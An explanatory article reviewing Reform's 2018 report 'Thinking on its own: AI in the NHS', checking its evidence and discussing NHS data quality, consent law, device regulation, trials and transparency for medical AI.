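# Reform's 2018 report "Thinking on its own: AI in the NHS"

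## The NHS in 2017 and the report's case for AI

*Thinking on its own*, by Eleonora Harwich and Kate Laycock, is a policy report on artificial intelligence (AI) in England's National Health Service (NHS). Reform, a London think tank, published it in January 2018. Harwich and Laycock described how they thought AI could help patients and staff, discussed the obstacles, and made 16 recommendations to government, regulators and NHS bodies.

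Reform works on public services. Nick Herbert, later a Conservative MP, and Andrew Haldenby founded it in 2001. Its funding comes from corporate sponsorship, donations and some grants. It has no connection with the political party Reform UK, and in May 2025 it changed its name to Re:State because people kept confusing the two. Harwich was its head of digital and tech innovation. She told MPs that its interest was value for money in public services, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018).

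The report addresses its recommendations to many organisations because the NHS is made up of separate bodies. Trusts run the hospitals. General practitioners (GPs), or family doctors, mostly run their own practices under contract. In 2017 NHS England set national priorities, while NHS Digital, which has since merged into it, ran the national data and IT systems. That year, 44 Sustainability and Transformation Partnerships, regional groupings of NHS bodies and local councils, planned changes to local services. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines and medical devices, including medical software.

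Harwich and Laycock reviewed the literature and carried out 35 semi-structured interviews. Staff of IBM, DeepMind (the London AI company that Google bought in 2014), the data firm Health Catalyst and the consultancy PwC were among those who gave interviews or commented on drafts. That is normal for a think tank, and in 2017 companies held much of the practical knowledge of medical AI. But these firms had products or advice to sell to health services, which matters because a good deal of the evidence for AI's benefits came from suppliers.

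Three policy documents form the background to the report. NHS England's Five Year Forward View of 2014 was a plan to narrow three gaps: in health, in the quality of care, and in funding and efficiency. The Life Sciences Industrial Strategy, which Sir John Bell led in 2017, treated NHS data as a national economic asset. Later that year Dame Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti reviewed the British AI industry for the government and recommended ways to grow it. Both 2017 documents were about industry and were enthusiastic about AI in healthcare. Harwich and Laycock took their structure from the Forward View, so they had to explain what AI would do for a health service short of money.

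### How much AI the NHS was using

Harwich and Laycock called the NHS's adoption of AI "piecemeal". Their main figure came from a 2017 press release, *New data reveals nearly half of NHS Trusts are investing in AI*, by Nuance Communications, which sells speech recognition software. Nuance sent a freedom of information request to 45 NHS trusts, and 30 replied. Of those, 43 per cent were investing in AI that would let patients "self-help" when using services.

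The 43 per cent represents about 13 trusts, or 29 per cent of those Nuance asked, and it is not known what the 15 trusts that didn't reply were doing. Nuance had in mind virtual assistants, speech recognition and chatbots, which closely match its own products and do not diagnose patients. It is also unclear how committed the trusts were, because Hill (2017), in *Majority of NHS Trusts still rely on paper records*, wrote at one point that the 43 per cent were "considering" how to use AI, which requires no spending.

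In 93 per cent of the trusts that replied to the same request, staff still wrote some reports by hand. This number is less exciting but probably deserves more weight.

Later surveys disagreed about how many trusts used AI. Nuance repeated its survey after two years, asking 40 trusts and hearing from 26. Nuance's *AI deployments on the rise as NHS invests in tech* (2019) reports that five of these (19 per cent) had deployed AI and another 38 per cent were considering it. Six months later the cloud data company NetApp obtained answers covering 61 trusts and found that 52 per cent had already deployed AI, according to Digital Health's *‘More than half’ of NHS trusts engaged in AI projects, report suggests* (2019). A fifth of those users, or around six trusts, had it in clinical care. Adoption can hardly have risen from 19 to 52 per cent between June and December. More likely, the two companies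 asked different trusts different questions and counted different things as AI.

The report's definition of AI would not have helped much, because it covers both dictation software and cancer detectors. Harwich and Laycock described AI as technologies that let machines do highly complex tasks that would need intelligence if a person did them. In her evidence to the committee, Harwich made a more useful distinction between newer AI and older "expert systems", which follow rules written by specialists. The NHS had used expert systems much more widely. Newer systems mostly rely on machine learning, where the software works out its own rules from a large number of examples. "Piecemeal" fairly describes the NHS's use of newer AI in 2017, and is a safer description than any of the percentages.

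### Three gaps, and what AI could do about them

The gap in health and wellbeing concerns illness that the NHS could have prevented or caught sooner. Harwich and Laycock hoped that prediction would help. A machine-learning system can find patterns that preceded poor outcomes in past patients' records and use them to score current patients for risk. *Thinking on its own* gives the example of people who already have a condition and are more likely than others to develop complications from it. The NHS could then target early treatment at them. Harwich and Laycock also expected software to interpret readings from fitness trackers, so that people would know more about their own bodies. Risk scores help only if somebody acts on them, and a clinic with no appointments to offer can do little for the high-risk patients it identifies.

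The second gap, in care and quality, is that patients with the same illness get better treatment in some places than in others. The argument is that weaker services would catch up if every clinician had the same expert software. Harwich and Laycock pointed to IBM's Watson, which could process new medical literature alongside a patient's data and suggest diagnoses and treatments. They also cited software that interpreted mammograms, as well as experimental robots that stitched better than surgeons. Hospitals could already buy Watson, though that did not mean its advice was good, while the robots were still years away from operating theatres.

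The report argued that software could help close the gap in efficiency and funding by taking over routine tasks, directing patients to the right service and helping people look after themselves. One application used the severity of a trauma patient's injury to identify where the hospital should treat them on arrival. Choosing the right place first avoids the work of arranging a move later. The efficiency case was perhaps the most believable of the report's three, because the task is narrow and the hospital can check afterwards whether the software chose well.

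### Checking the diabetes and mammography figures

A reader can trace two of the report's most impressive numbers back to where they started.

In one example, Harwich and Laycock reported that average HbA1c fell from 8.0 to 7.0 per cent in 180 days among members of a diabetes programme run by Livongo, an American company. HbA1c measures how much of the haemoglobin in the blood has sugar attached to it, and it reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. A drop of a whole percentage point is large, but the figure came from Livongo's own outcomes report, which the company publicised in a press release.

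Besides Livongo's obvious interest in the result, there are two problems. First, the average might have fallen without the programme. People tend to join a health programme when their numbers are bad, and bad numbers often improve somewhat whatever anyone does. Only a comparison with similar people outside the programme could separate that improvement from the programme's effect. Second, AI was at most one part of the programme, which Livongo described as a combination of connected technology, real-time personalised support and live coaching. If members did get better, much of the improvement may have come from the coaches, and the NHS would have had to pay for coaches too.

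The mammography claim has weaker support. Harwich and Laycock wrote that AI could interpret mammograms 30 times faster than humans and with great accuracy, citing Patel, Puppala and colleagues (2017), *Correlating mammographic and pathologic findings in clinical decision support*. For that paper, researchers at Houston Methodist Hospital in Texas wrote a program that extracted findings from radiologists' and pathologists' free-text reports, not from the mammograms themselves. They used it on patients whose mammograms fell into the category most suggestive of cancer, and it extracted the key characteristics for 543 of them. They then checked whether features in the mammogram reports were associated with particular subtypes of breast cancer, and found, for instance, that tumours with oestrogen receptors were more likely to have spiky edges.

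So a radiologist had read every image before the software started. The study could not have measured how well AI detects cancer anyway, because everyone in the final group had it. Yee (2016) explained in *AI could help reduce unnecessary breast biopsies* that the search first found 717 patients with suspicious mammograms and biopsies, and the team kept the 543 with invasive cancer. Yee called the work a proof of concept and reported that the team distinguished it from computer-aided detection, which is software that marks suspicious spots on images.

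The hospital's publicity seems to be the source of the mistaken idea that the software, which searches text, reads mammograms. The ASCO Post's *Artificial Intelligence May Expedite Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* carried an account in which the software "reliably interprets mammograms". The next sentence describes it turning patient charts into diagnostic information at 30 times human speed and with 99 per cent accuracy. Charts are the written records, so the second sentence is roughly right and the first is wrong. The figure of 30 does not quite fit the account's other numbers either. Two clinicians needed 50 to 70 hours to review 50 charts, while the software reviewed 500 in "a few hours". At the clinicians' pace, 500 charts would have taken at least 500 hours, which makes the ratio closer to 100 than 30.

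Harwich and Laycock also repeated the claim from this publicity that one in every two healthy women is told she has cancer. They should have questioned it. A woman with a false positive on a mammogram is called back for more tests, not told that she has cancer, and half of all healthy women could get a false positive only over many years of repeated screening.

Better evidence now supports a more modest version of the claim. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports the main results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, as in the NHS. In the other kind, software sorted the mammograms into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and helped the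 radiologists spot cancers.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial was designed around the outcome in the last row, because a cancer that appears between two screenings may be one that the first screening missed. The rate with AI was 12 per cent lower, but the uncertainty range runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to count anything up to 20 per cent higher as "no worse", so the result met that standard but did not prove that the software prevents such cancers. The evidence for a gain in sensitivity is stronger, although the gain held for invasive cancers and not for the earliest, contained ones. The specificity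 figure means that about 15 in every 1,000 healthy women in this trial had a false alarm, which gives some idea of how inaccurate the "one in two" line was.

Earlier results from the same trial showed 44 per cent less screen-reading work for radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. At that rate, a screening service could screen a little under twice as many women with the same radiologists. That would be a big help to a service short of radiologists, but it is far short of 30 times as many, because a radiologist still looks at every case. Harwich and Laycock picked a use of AI that turned out well, though the paper they cited for it could not have shown that it would.

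### What it would mean for staff

Harwich and Laycock expected AI to relieve NHS staff mainly by reducing paperwork. Virtual assistants would help medical staff with administration, and other software would improve the planning of operations and clinics. It was unclear how much time this could free, because the report's estimates of the time trainee doctors spent on administration ranged from 15 to 70 per cent. If software halved that load, a trainee would get back between 7.5 and 35 per cent of the working week. The lower figure would be a welcome improvement, but the higher one would change how many doctors a hospital needs, so planners could do very little with the range.

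Some evidence did accumulate for the more modest uses. Homerton, an east London hospital, cut the time it took to send patients their clinic letters from 17 days to two after it introduced speech recognition, and saved more than £150,000 a year on outside typists. Nuance supplied both the software and the figures, so the figures call for some caution. But a hospital knows when its letters go out and what it pays for typing, so these figures are much easier to check than an average blood-sugar level.

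Harwich and Laycock responded to the fear that machines would replace doctors by describing AI in medicine as a decision-support tool. In their account, the software advises, but a clinician decides and remains legally responsible. They acknowledged that a recommendation can sway the clinician reading it. They also expected clinicians to reject systems that gave no indication of how they had reached a result, or that had not been shown to be safe and to help patients.

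The most practical worry in "Thinking on its own" was that the software would be hard to use. The NHS had a record of buying technology without changing how staff worked, so they ended up doing the old job and entering data into the computer as well. An AI system with a clumsy interface would add to the paperwork it was supposed to remove. This is a good point, and it does not depend on any forecast about AI.

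The first two recommendations in *Thinking on its own* follow from this. The first is that NHS Digital and the 44 regional partnerships should consider producing reviews of how AI could gradually become part of their plans for local services. The report warns that AI should not determine the purpose of those plans: "AI is an enabler not the vision." The second is that NHS England and NICE should create a clear framework for buying AI systems, so that the NHS does not purchase complicated and unintuitive products. The second recommendation is stronger because a buying framework can keep bad products out of hospitals, whereas the first leaves NHS Digital and the partnerships free to decide against producing a review.

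Patients also had to be willing to use AI. The report quoted survey figures of 47, 37 and 3 per cent for public willingness, a spread so wide that the answers must have depended heavily on what the pollsters asked people to accept. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported a survey by PwC and the pollster YouGov in which 39 per cent of people in the UK were willing to use AI and robotics for their healthcare and 50 per cent were unwilling. A PwC partner told the magazine that well over half of 18 to 24-year-olds would be willing. That is encouraging for the long run, but older people use the NHS most. Trust in how the NHS handled patient records was a separate problem, and the failure of care.data, a national scheme to pool GP records, had made it worse.

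### What the witnesses told MPs in January 2018

The committee held its hearing on 16 January 2018, as part of an inquiry into algorithms in decision-making. Harwich appeared with Dominic King, the clinical lead at DeepMind Health and a former surgeon; Ian Hudson, the chief executive of the MHRA; and Harry Hemingway, a professor at University College London who said that he represented no particular organisation. All four thought that AI had great potential in healthcare. Any disagreement was over how much of that potential had been demonstrated so far.

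Hemingway said that studies of medical AI were multiplying, but that they tested whether the computer did better than the human, when the NHS needed to know whether patients lived longer or suffered less and whether it saved money. He described a pyramid with thousands of published medical algorithms at the bottom, most of them older than modern AI and easy to develop. Very few prove valid when tested, clinicians use only a tiny proportion, and those that benefit patients are at the very top. By that standard, most of the report's examples belonged near the bottom. Even the Swedish mammography trial, eight years later, counted cancers rather than deaths.

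King told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that he would struggle to name any example of the kind of advanced AI DeepMind was building that a health system had deployed at scale with robust clinical evidence of benefit. He said there was "quite a lot of hype". He had good reason to name an example if he could, since he worked for a company that hoped to supply such systems and his colleagues had helped with the report. He also told the MPs that if they walked into an NHS hospital that day, they would find paper prescriptions, doctors with pagers and referrals coming in by fax, and that these problems needed sorting out first.

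## What the report said about NHS data

The paper prescriptions and fax machines that King described were a problem for AI as well as for patients, because a machine-learning system can learn only from records that a computer can read. Half of the 16 recommendations in *Thinking on its own*, numbers 3 to 10, cover how the NHS records patient data and who may use it.

### The feedback loop

Harwich and Laycock described a cycle in which a patient's data go into the system, the system produces a recommendation, somebody acts on it, and the result goes back in as new data to improve later recommendations.

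The NHS rarely recorded data that way. Suppose software predicts a foot ulcer in a woman with diabetes and recommends an appointment with a podiatrist. Her GP books one, and no ulcer appears. If the software receives the result but not the record of the appointment, her case looks like a false alarm, and the next patient like her will get a lower risk score. Omitting an action from the data can therefore do more harm than omitting a patient, because the software then learns something false.

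Nearly two years later, Scobie and Castle-Clarke (2019), in *Implementing learning health systems in the UK NHS*, found that the complete loop was still rare. Most British examples concentrated on gathering data and did much less to improve care with the findings. They relied on a 20-person seminar and a short literature review, so they may have missed some good local projects. They also found a staffing problem that better records alone would not have fixed, because NHS analysts worked mainly on performance and regulation and few people were left to study whether a treatment had helped.

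GPs had far better records than hospitals. Almost every British practice already kept electronic records by 2011 (Nicholson, Tate and colleagues, *What does validation of cases in electronic record databases mean?*, 2011). Hospitals still kept much of their information on paper. A system could therefore have years of a patient's GP records but lack her hospital records, which often contain the outcome. The report's third recommendation was that the NHS should finish digitising its data and produce all new data in machine-readable form. Digitising alone would not have been enough, because most software in 2018 could process a scanned letter only as an image.

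Harwich and Laycock saw two assets in the NHS that many other countries lacked. One was the NHS number, which identifies a patient throughout the service and lets staff link records without guessing from names and birthdays. The other was the hospitals' digital archives of X-rays and other scans.

The archives needed work before AI researchers could use them. King told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that DeepMind had spent many months cleaning and labelling eye scans from Moorfields Eye Hospital before its research could start. This kind of system can learn from an image only after somebody has labelled what it shows, and the NHS had no collections labelled in that detail. Researchers also could not ask a central body for every MRI scan of a right knee from the past two years.

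### Data quality and the arthritis example

Good training data should be accurate, complete, up to date and consistent. GP records are the NHS's best, but they can fall short on all four. A GP may enter a code for a suspected disease and not remove it after ruling the disease out. Other diagnoses are never coded. Nicholson and colleagues cited an estimate that only half of HIV-positive patients had the diagnosis coded in their GP records, and suggested that doctors may deliberately leave stigmatising conditions uncoded.

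GPs also enter codes late. *Optimising Use of Electronic Health Records to Describe the Presentation* (Nicholson, Ford and colleagues, 2013) examined the records of 5,843 people with rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. Before any GP entered the code for the disease, about 34 per cent had received a drug specific to it and 42 per cent had been referred to a rheumatologist.

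On consistency, *Thinking on its own* reported that using different sets of diagnostic codes could change the estimated incidence of rheumatoid arthritis (the rate at which new cases appear) nearly sevenfold. Harwich and Laycock took the figure from a 2017 review by Williams, Kontopantelis and colleagues, *Clinical code set engineering for reusing EHR data for research*. But it dates from at least 2011, when Nicholson, Tate and colleagues reported a sevenfold variation between estimates and attributed most of it to the lists of codes that researchers had chosen.

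The system gives GPs many codes for the same swollen joints, some for a firm diagnosis and others for a symptom or a test. Anyone who wants to count cases has to decide which codes qualify. In an invented population of 100,000 adults, suppose 50 people develop the disease in one year. A strict list of codes, limited to the firmest diagnoses, would give 15 new cases, while a loose list, which includes any code that suggests inflamed joints, would give 100.

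A system trained on the strict list would learn from at least 35 sick people labelled as healthy. If it reproduced its labels perfectly, it would miss at least 70 per cent of the real cases. A system trained on the loose list would learn from at least 50 healthy people labelled as sick, and at least half of its alerts would be false. Either system would score perfectly in a test that used the same list, so the developer would have no reason to look further.

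Smaller differences in real data can still matter. *Changes in the pharmacological management of rheumatoid arthritis over two decades* reports 71,411 patients with at least one diagnosis of the disease in their records. Requiring two diagnoses cuts the number to 44,426, and requiring one diagnosis plus a prescription for a disease-modifying drug cuts it to 45,438. Either rule excludes more than a third of the patients, even though their condition has not changed.

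Late codes would also cause a problem for systems meant to predict a disease before doctors diagnose it. If a developer building such a system for arthritis uses the date of the code as the date of diagnosis, many patients will already be taking arthritis drugs during the "before" period. The system would learn to predict arthritis from those drugs, so it would do well in testing without giving GPs any new information.

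Some of the missing information was in the notes that doctors typed next to the codes. Ford, Nicholson and colleagues (2013), in *Optimising the use of electronic health records to estimate the incidence*, searched the notes of 6,387 patients for relevant words. In 29 per cent, the notes contained a term for rheumatoid arthritis before the diagnostic code appeared. Only 3 per cent had a code for synovitis, an inflammation of the joint lining, but the notes mentioned it in another 17 per cent. These figures are rough because a keyword search cannot distinguish "synovitis" from "no synovitis". Language models now make that distinction much better, so the notes are more useful than they were in 2018, though names and private details are harder to remove from notes than from codes.

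The report made two recommendations about data quality. The first was that NHS buyers should consider how easy a data-collection system is to use, since a rushed doctor facing a badly designed screen will pick whichever code comes first. The second was to require NHS organisations to submit data to NHS Digital's Data Quality Maturity Index, which scores them on such things as whether they fill in the required fields with permitted values. This would expose the worst record-keepers but do little about the arthritis problem, where every code is a permitted value and the problem is what the codes mean.

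### "Treasure trove"

Data quality was one of Harwich's main points at the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee hearing in January 2018. She said that poor data could entrench health inequalities. She also said that trusts and GPs had categorised diseases differently depending on who supplied their IT, which made their records hard to link. A standard system of codes was on its way. Norman Lamb, the chair, suggested that the older data must then be of limited value. Hemingway disagreed, calling the historical data "a treasure trove". He said there were ways around the inconsistent codes, and that the data repeatedly turned out better than people thought.

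Good evidence supports Hemingway's view. Nicholson and colleagues noted that reviews of GP research data had confirmed about 90 per cent of coded diagnoses. Gaps in the data can also be partly filled. Nicholson, Ford and colleagues described a comparison with a cancer registry in which 19.3 per cent of the patients had no cancer code in their GP records, but a combination of codes, abnormal test results and prescriptions identified 96.3 per cent of all the patients.

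But most of those confirmations checked the codes that were present, and few studies looked for patients whose codes were missing. Repairing the data also takes people who know how GPs work. I think both witnesses were right, Hemingway about what experienced researchers can do with NHS records and Harwich about what happens when somebody trains a system on the raw codes.

The English NHS did adopt standard codes, in a vocabulary called SNOMED CT. Scott, Whittle and colleagues (2022) had to update their disease definitions because of the change in *Rheumatoid arthritis, psoriatic arthritis, and axial spondyloarthritis epidemiology in England*. A shared vocabulary deals with Harwich's complaint about IT suppliers, but researchers still have to choose which codes to include in their definitions. *Checklist and guidance on creating codelists for electronic health records research* sets out nine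 steps and 26 items for doing so.

### Getting access to the records

The most familiar barrier was a lack of interoperability. King told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that his premature son had been treated at four excellent London hospitals, none of which had linked records. Scotland had common laboratory systems, so a doctor in Glasgow could see a blood test from Aberdeen. In north London, a doctor might have to phone a colleague at the next hospital to get a result.

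Harwich and Laycock recommended that every supplier of health IT be required to build in interoperability from the start, so that staff could move data from one system to another. They took this idea from a 2016 review led by the American doctor Robert Wachter. This recommendation is probably the most useful of the eight on data, since it would help patients even if no hospital bought an AI system.

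"Thinking on its own" also recommended that NHS Digital commission a review of how the NHS could use data from wearables and sensors. NHS records mostly describe people when they are ill, whereas a tracker could show a patient's heart rate on an ordinary day. However, the people who buy trackers are not typical patients, so the data could introduce its own biases.

Even where the technology worked, staff and companies struggled to find out which organisation held what data and who could approve its use. The report recommended an interactive guide, such as a chatbot, which NHS Digital would develop with industry, the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator) and the National Data Guardian, who speaks for patients on confidentiality. This seems a weak remedy, because applicants would still have to go through a confusing approval process even if a chatbot explained it.

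Pulse quoted the report as saying there were "definite cultural barriers" to sharing data among cautious professionals and organisations. Staff could refuse a lawful request because they believed, or found it safer to assume, that the law forbade it. Their caution had some basis, because the regulator had recently criticised the Royal Free hospital in London over the patient records it gave DeepMind.

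### Three types of data, and the law

Harwich and Laycock divided patient data into three types, with different rules on consent:

- Identifiable data, such as a record with a name and address, need the patient's consent. Doctors can take this as implied when they use the record for that patient's own care.
- De-personalised data have had the obvious identifiers removed or replaced with a code, but somebody with the right information could still work out who the patient is. Researchers can use them without asking each patient.
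- Anonymised data cannot reasonably be traced to anyone, and need no consent.

King gave the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee much the same account of de-personalised and anonymised data. The account is a fair guide to research practice, but it makes de-personalised data sound closer to anonymised data than they are in law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, data that can be linked back to a person using extra information kept elsewhere are "pseudonymised" and remain personal data. Most of what the report called de-personalised falls into this category.

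Researchers do not necessarily need consent, because it is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. A hospital or university can often rely on a task in the public interest instead. Data protection law still requires any organisation, including a company, to have a legal ground, tell people how it uses their data, keep the data secure and answer to the regulator, and breaking that law can be expensive.

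AI also blurs the line between research and care. Darren Jones, an MP on the committee, asked what should happen if a patient agrees to anonymous research and a doctor later re-identifies the data to treat that patient. Hemingway said he did not think there was a clear answer.

### Trust and care.data

To show that the public was uneasy, *Thinking on its own* cited a 2014 Ipsos MORI survey in which 41 per cent of people trusted their GP surgery with their data and 35 per cent trusted the wider NHS. (The second figure should be 36, according to Ipsos MORI's *Public attitudes to the use and sharing of their data*.) These figures count only people who rated their trust at 8 or above on a scale from 0 to 10. Just 15 per cent gave their GP surgery a score of 4 or less, and 17 per cent gave the NHS one. Most of the rest gave scores in the middle. GP surgeries and the NHS also ranked highest of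 the 15 institutions in the survey, so it is better evidence of lukewarm trust than of distrust.

People were much less comfortable with the sale of data. In Ipsos' *New research finds data trust deficit with lessons for policymakers*, 84 per cent said the government should not raise money by selling health records to private healthcare companies. Support for sharing data within government rose from 33 to 55 per cent when respondents were told the data would be anonymous.

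The care.data scheme showed what could happen when the NHS neglected these worries. It would have used patients' GP records for planning and research unless they opted out. Many patients did not understand what they were being asked to accept, and GPs, whom they would naturally have asked, were unsure of their own legal responsibilities. The GPs' uncertainty "led to poor engagement", according to the report as quoted in Pulse. The government abandoned the scheme in 2016.

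Harwich told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that opting out can skew the data and so affect other patients. She called for a renewed "social contract" on data. The risk of skewed data is a reasonable argument for explaining the scheme properly, but a poor one for making it harder to opt out.

### Who should profit

Companies need data to build medical AI products, and few organisations had data to match the NHS's. Harwich and Laycock recommended that NHS Digital list the datasets suitable for training AI, such as collections of scans, and make them easier for companies to obtain. They also recommended that the Department of Health and the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, draw up a national framework for generating commercial value from patient data in ways that benefit the NHS.

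Deals made at the time show why a framework seemed necessary. King told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that Moorfields would get any eventual product free, either for a set number of years or permanently, and could share the labelled scans with other researchers. DeepMind and its partners had talked more about sharing revenue than about sharing intellectual property. Jones, who had worked in commercial law, found it odd to give away something so valuable for benefits that nobody had clearly defined.

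Hemingway thought it somewhat premature to discuss the value of products that might not work, but he strongly supported a framework. That uncertainty is arguably a reason to agree terms early. Before anyone knows whether a product works, a hospital can ask for a share of future revenue at little cost to the company. Once the product succeeds, the company has the software and much less reason to negotiate. A single trust bargaining with Google also has less expertise and less to offer than the NHS as a whole would.

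Many people would have opposed sharing the data with companies even if the NHS had got a good price for it. When Ipsos MORI asked about government bodies sharing anonymised data with companies to improve their products, 26 per cent were in favour and 41 per cent against. Mentioning strict controls raised support by one percentage point.

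## What the report said about safety, transparency and accountability

The last six recommendations in *Thinking on its own* cover how regulators should check medical AI, what people should know about it, and who should be accountable for its mistakes.

| No. | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | MHRA and NHS Digital | Set up a team to write a framework for safe and ethical AI, covering trials before release and monitoring afterwards |
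| 12 | NHS Digital, the MHRA and Caldicott Guardians (who protect patient confidentiality in NHS organisations) | Create a framework of "AI explainability", under which every organisation using AI in the NHS publishes certain facts about it |
| 13 | MHRA | Require access to training data, and to the procedures for preparing them, as part of certification |
| 14 | MHRA and NHS Digital | Design a framework for testing AI for bias, and apply it to training data |
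| 15 | Technology companies | Answer for system failures as makers of drugs and devices do |
| 16 | Department of Health, MHRA and the Care Quality Commission (which inspects hospitals and GP practices) | Write clear guidelines on how staff should use AI as a decision-support tool |

### Device classes and CE marking

In 2018 any software that counted as a medical device needed a CE mark, which declared that it met European safety rules. Those rules divided devices into four classes by risk. Makers of class I devices, which had the lowest risk, could declare this themselves and register with the MHRA. For classes IIa, IIb and III, an outside organisation called a notified body had to assess the device first. The MHRA supervised the notified bodies and could act if a product on the market turned out to be unsafe.

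Harwich and Laycock wrote that most clinical software fell into class I, which meant that its makers certified it themselves. Hudson told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that this was true of "a lot" of algorithms, and that new European regulations would move them into class II. The existing rules were already stricter on paper than this suggests, since the 2016 edition of the MHRA's *Medical device stand-alone software including apps (including IVDMDs)* generally puts devices intended for diagnosis in class IIa, or in IIb if they are potentially hazardous.

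The MHRA's 2020 guidance put software in class IIa if it provided "decisive information" for a diagnosis, according to the law firm CMS's *MHRA releases updated guidance on medical device software and apps*. A company could argue that its program fell outside this class because it only gave the doctor something to consider. The program might not count as a medical device at all, because the guidance treats software as unlikely to be a device if it explains the options and a health professional chooses between them. Software is more likely to count as a device if it interprets data that the professional never looks at.

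Harwich and Laycock called AI a decision-support tool partly to reassure doctors. The same description could let a company avoid outside checks, but the MHRA did not allow companies to make medical claims in their advertising and then add a disclaimer that the product was not a medical device.

### Why AI strained the rules

The report gives two reasons why AI was a poor fit for these rules. One is that its autonomy varies. A program might mark a shadow on a scan for a radiologist to check, or it might clear the scan without human review. The same model could do both, but a mistake is much more dangerous in the second case. The device class depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so if a hospital gradually stops checking the results, the risk rises but the class stays the same.

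The other reason is that some algorithms keep learning after release, while most of the rules assume a fixed product. When a company updates a fixed program, the new version can be assessed again. But a continuously learning algorithm may change with every patient, so the version in use may no longer be the one that was tested. Hudson told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that nobody had yet worked out the best way to regulate such systems. King said that learning from one patient to help the next was what his field ultimately meant by advanced AI.

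An algorithm that changes after testing could get worse. In *Regulator against the machine*, Evans, then a researcher at the King's Fund, a health think tank, suggested showing clinicians the changed algorithm's reasoning next to that of the tested one. This would show when the two disagreed, but the doctor would have to decide which was right without any more information about the patient.

### Four ways to do harm

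Harwich and Laycock identified four ways in which an AI system can harm patients. An invented program that advises GPs on whether to refer patients urgently for suspected bowel cancer can illustrate all four. It uses a patient's age, symptoms, history and blood tests to estimate the chance of cancer, and recommends referral if the estimate is 3 per cent or more.

- **Its knowledge may be wrong or biased.** GPs have seldom sent people under 50 for a colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel with a camera. Few of their cancers are in the records, so the program learns that younger people hardly ever have the disease.
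- **It may reason badly from correct facts.** People who have had growths called polyps removed go for regular colonoscopies, and in these records they develop few cancers. The program concludes that a history of polyps makes cancer unlikely, and gives a low score to a man who has missed his last two examinations.
- **It may fail in unusual cases.** A woman has thalassaemia, an inherited disorder that makes red blood cells small whether or not she is bleeding. The program has met almost nobody like her, but it still produces a score.
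- **Patients may not accept its criteria.** Of 1,000 patients with a 2 per cent chance of cancer, the program refers none, although about 20 have the disease. The threshold spares the other 980 an unpleasant procedure, but some of them would have preferred to have it.

Ordinary accuracy tests would not catch all of these. As with the arthritis codes, a test on the same kind of records would not reveal the missing cancers in younger people. Testers have to look for rare conditions deliberately. In *Reforming the NHS with AI*, Dent-Spargo (2018) concluded from the report that AI systems need extensive stress-testing to show how they cope with unexpected hazards. Testing cannot settle whether 3 per cent is the right threshold, because that depends on how people weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary colonoscopy.

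### Should AI go through trials like a drug?

Recommendation 11 leaves the MHRA and NHS Digital to decide what trials a system should pass before release. Hemingway told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the rules for new drugs were a good starting point. He wanted randomised trials of some algorithms to see whether they improved patient outcomes. Researchers could randomly choose which GP practices received the bowel program, then compare how many cancers each group caught early and how many healthy people had colonoscopies.

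His reason was that every publication he had read on healthcare AI was positive, which was "probably" not the truth. He also warned that ineffective treatments and tools are hard to get rid of once clinicians have adopted them. To counter selective publication, King proposed that researchers publish their plans before a study starts, so that others can ask what happened to it.

Vicky Ford, an MP on the committee, suggested that medical devices already went through that sort of trial. Hemingway replied that devices "fly under a different radar". The MHRA guidance supports him. Makers needed clinical data for every device, but only some novel software might need a new clinical investigation. Hudson wanted checks proportionate to the risk, and did not think an algorithm necessarily needed the same testing as a new gene therapy.

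Both positions are reasonable, since a trial suitable for the bowel program would be excessive for a program that books appointments. The harder problem is that drugs do not change over time, as Hemingway conceded, but continuously learning systems do. The results of a two-year trial of such a system would apply to an earlier version of the software. For these systems, the monitoring in recommendation 11 is at least as important as the trial.

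### What "transparency" means

People who ask for transparent AI may want to understand how the model works, to see its code, or to know why it reached a particular result. The report describes a need for one of these but recommends something else.

Understanding the model is the hardest part. A machine-learning system may depend on millions of numbers adjusted during training, and even its developers often cannot translate them into medical reasons. People call such a system a "black box", and that description is still largely true of the most capable systems in 2026.

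Disclosing the code is technically easy, but companies regard it as their property, and most doctors would learn very little from it. King told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that he did not himself understand the hundreds of thousands of lines in DeepMind's software. He did not object outright to publishing code, but worried that others might use it without the safety monitoring that went with it. The bowel program's code would show how the program calculated a score, but not that GPs had rarely referred younger patients.

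Clinicians were asking for results to be explained. Harwich told the MPs that some rationale for a decision would help patients and staff to accept the technology. King said that no clinician wanted an algorithm that could not be questioned. If the bowel program shows that a patient's low score was mainly due to her normal blood count, her GP can question the score because she has been taking iron tablets, which could hide the effect of bleeding. Even a partial explanation can be useful in this way if it accurately describes what the program did.

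Recommendation 12 is titled "AI explainability" but does not call for explanations of how an AI application reaches its results. *Thinking on its own* recommends that each organisation publish on its website the purpose of its AI application, including the health benefits compared with the current situation. The organisation would also state what data the application used, how it used them and how anonymity was protected. This information would not help a GP decide whether to believe a score. Dent-Spargo went straight from the black-box problem to this recommendation, as though the recommendation solved it. Digital Health's *Think tank report argues AI could help with efficiencies within the NHS* (2018) described the recommendation more accurately by leaving out the word "explainability".

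The public statement would still have been useful. King pointed out that very few people knew which companies processed data at their local hospital. The comparison with current care is the most demanding part, since an organisation would have to say publicly what improvement it expected, although it would not have to prove that improvement.

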